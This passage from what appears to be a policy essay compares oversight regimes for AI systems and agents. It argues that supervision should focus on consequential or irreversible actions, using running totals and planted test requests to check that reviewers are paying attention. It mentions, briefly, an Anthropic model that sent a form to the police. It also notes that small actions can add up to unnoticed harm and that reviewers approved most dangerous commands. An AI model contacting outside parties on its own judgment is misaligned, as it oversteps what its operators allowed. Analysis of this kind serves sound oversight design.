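| Rule | Who supervises | What it covers | Who collects the evidence | What loosens or tightens it | Who bears the cost |
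|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's pilots | Doctors working with the company | Listed drugs and eligible patients | The company, with state audits | Doctors' agreement rates; a severe event restores full review | The company at first, then patients through fees |
| Article 14 | People chosen by the organization using the system | High-risk systems | Mainly the developer | No fixed result | Developer and user |
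| Microsoft's draft code | Whoever is directing the model | Microsoft's own models | Presumably Microsoft | No known result | Microsoft, and users whose tasks fail |
| OpenAI's controls | OpenAI staff and monitoring systems | Its own frontier models | OpenAI | A review before each wider use | OpenAI |
| Amodei's proposal | Government and outside evaluators | Companies with the most advanced models | Companies and outside testers | Time, unless the government blocks training | Mostly the companies |
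| Embedded evaluators | METR and others, without power to stop a model | What each agreement allows | The evaluators | No automatic change | The companies, at least in access and staff time |

Utah's rules are the only ones here with both a numerical result that loosens supervision and an event that automatically restores it. They are also the narrowest. The state could set a required agreement rate because a doctor can judge whether an acne prescription was right. It would be much harder to agree on a similar measure for an agent that both negotiates contracts and reorganizes databases. But the agent's operator could set one for each job, as Utah now does for each group of drugs. For example, the operator might let an agent issue refunds under $50 without approval after 1,000 reviewed cases, but still require approval for larger ones.

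### Supervising only the actions that matter

The most common objection to mandatory supervision is that it defeats the purpose of an agent. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses. Someone who must approve every step is choosing the means again and might as well do the work themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly consider the AI Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

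Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions to finish a task. If a person spends ten seconds reviewing each one, the review takes nearly three hours. At the 0.8 percent rate that Anthropic estimated, only eight of them would be irreversible, and a person could spend a minute on each and finish in eight minutes. The rest could go ahead with automatic checks and a searchable record. Requiring supervision only for consequential actions would therefore preserve most of the agent's speed.

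Deciding which actions matter is difficult. With Sedasys, engineers could do this in advance because the machine could take only a few kinds of action. An agent's operator can list payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, but a simple filter would not have distinguished the form that the Anthropic model sent to the police from any other web form. Harm can also build up from small steps. An agent that gives 500 customers a $20 discount has cost the company $10,000 without taking any action that looks serious. A running total, like the one the FDA recommends for drug pumps, would catch this better than approval of individual actions.

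Fewer requests don't guarantee careful review. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A rule that reserves supervision for eight important actions should also require the agent's operator to show that the reviewer understands those actions. The operator could occasionally add a harmless test to the requests, such as a payment to a fake account, and measure how often the reviewer stops it. If the reviewer approves most of the fake payments, the operator should lower the agent's spending limit instead of adding more approval requests.
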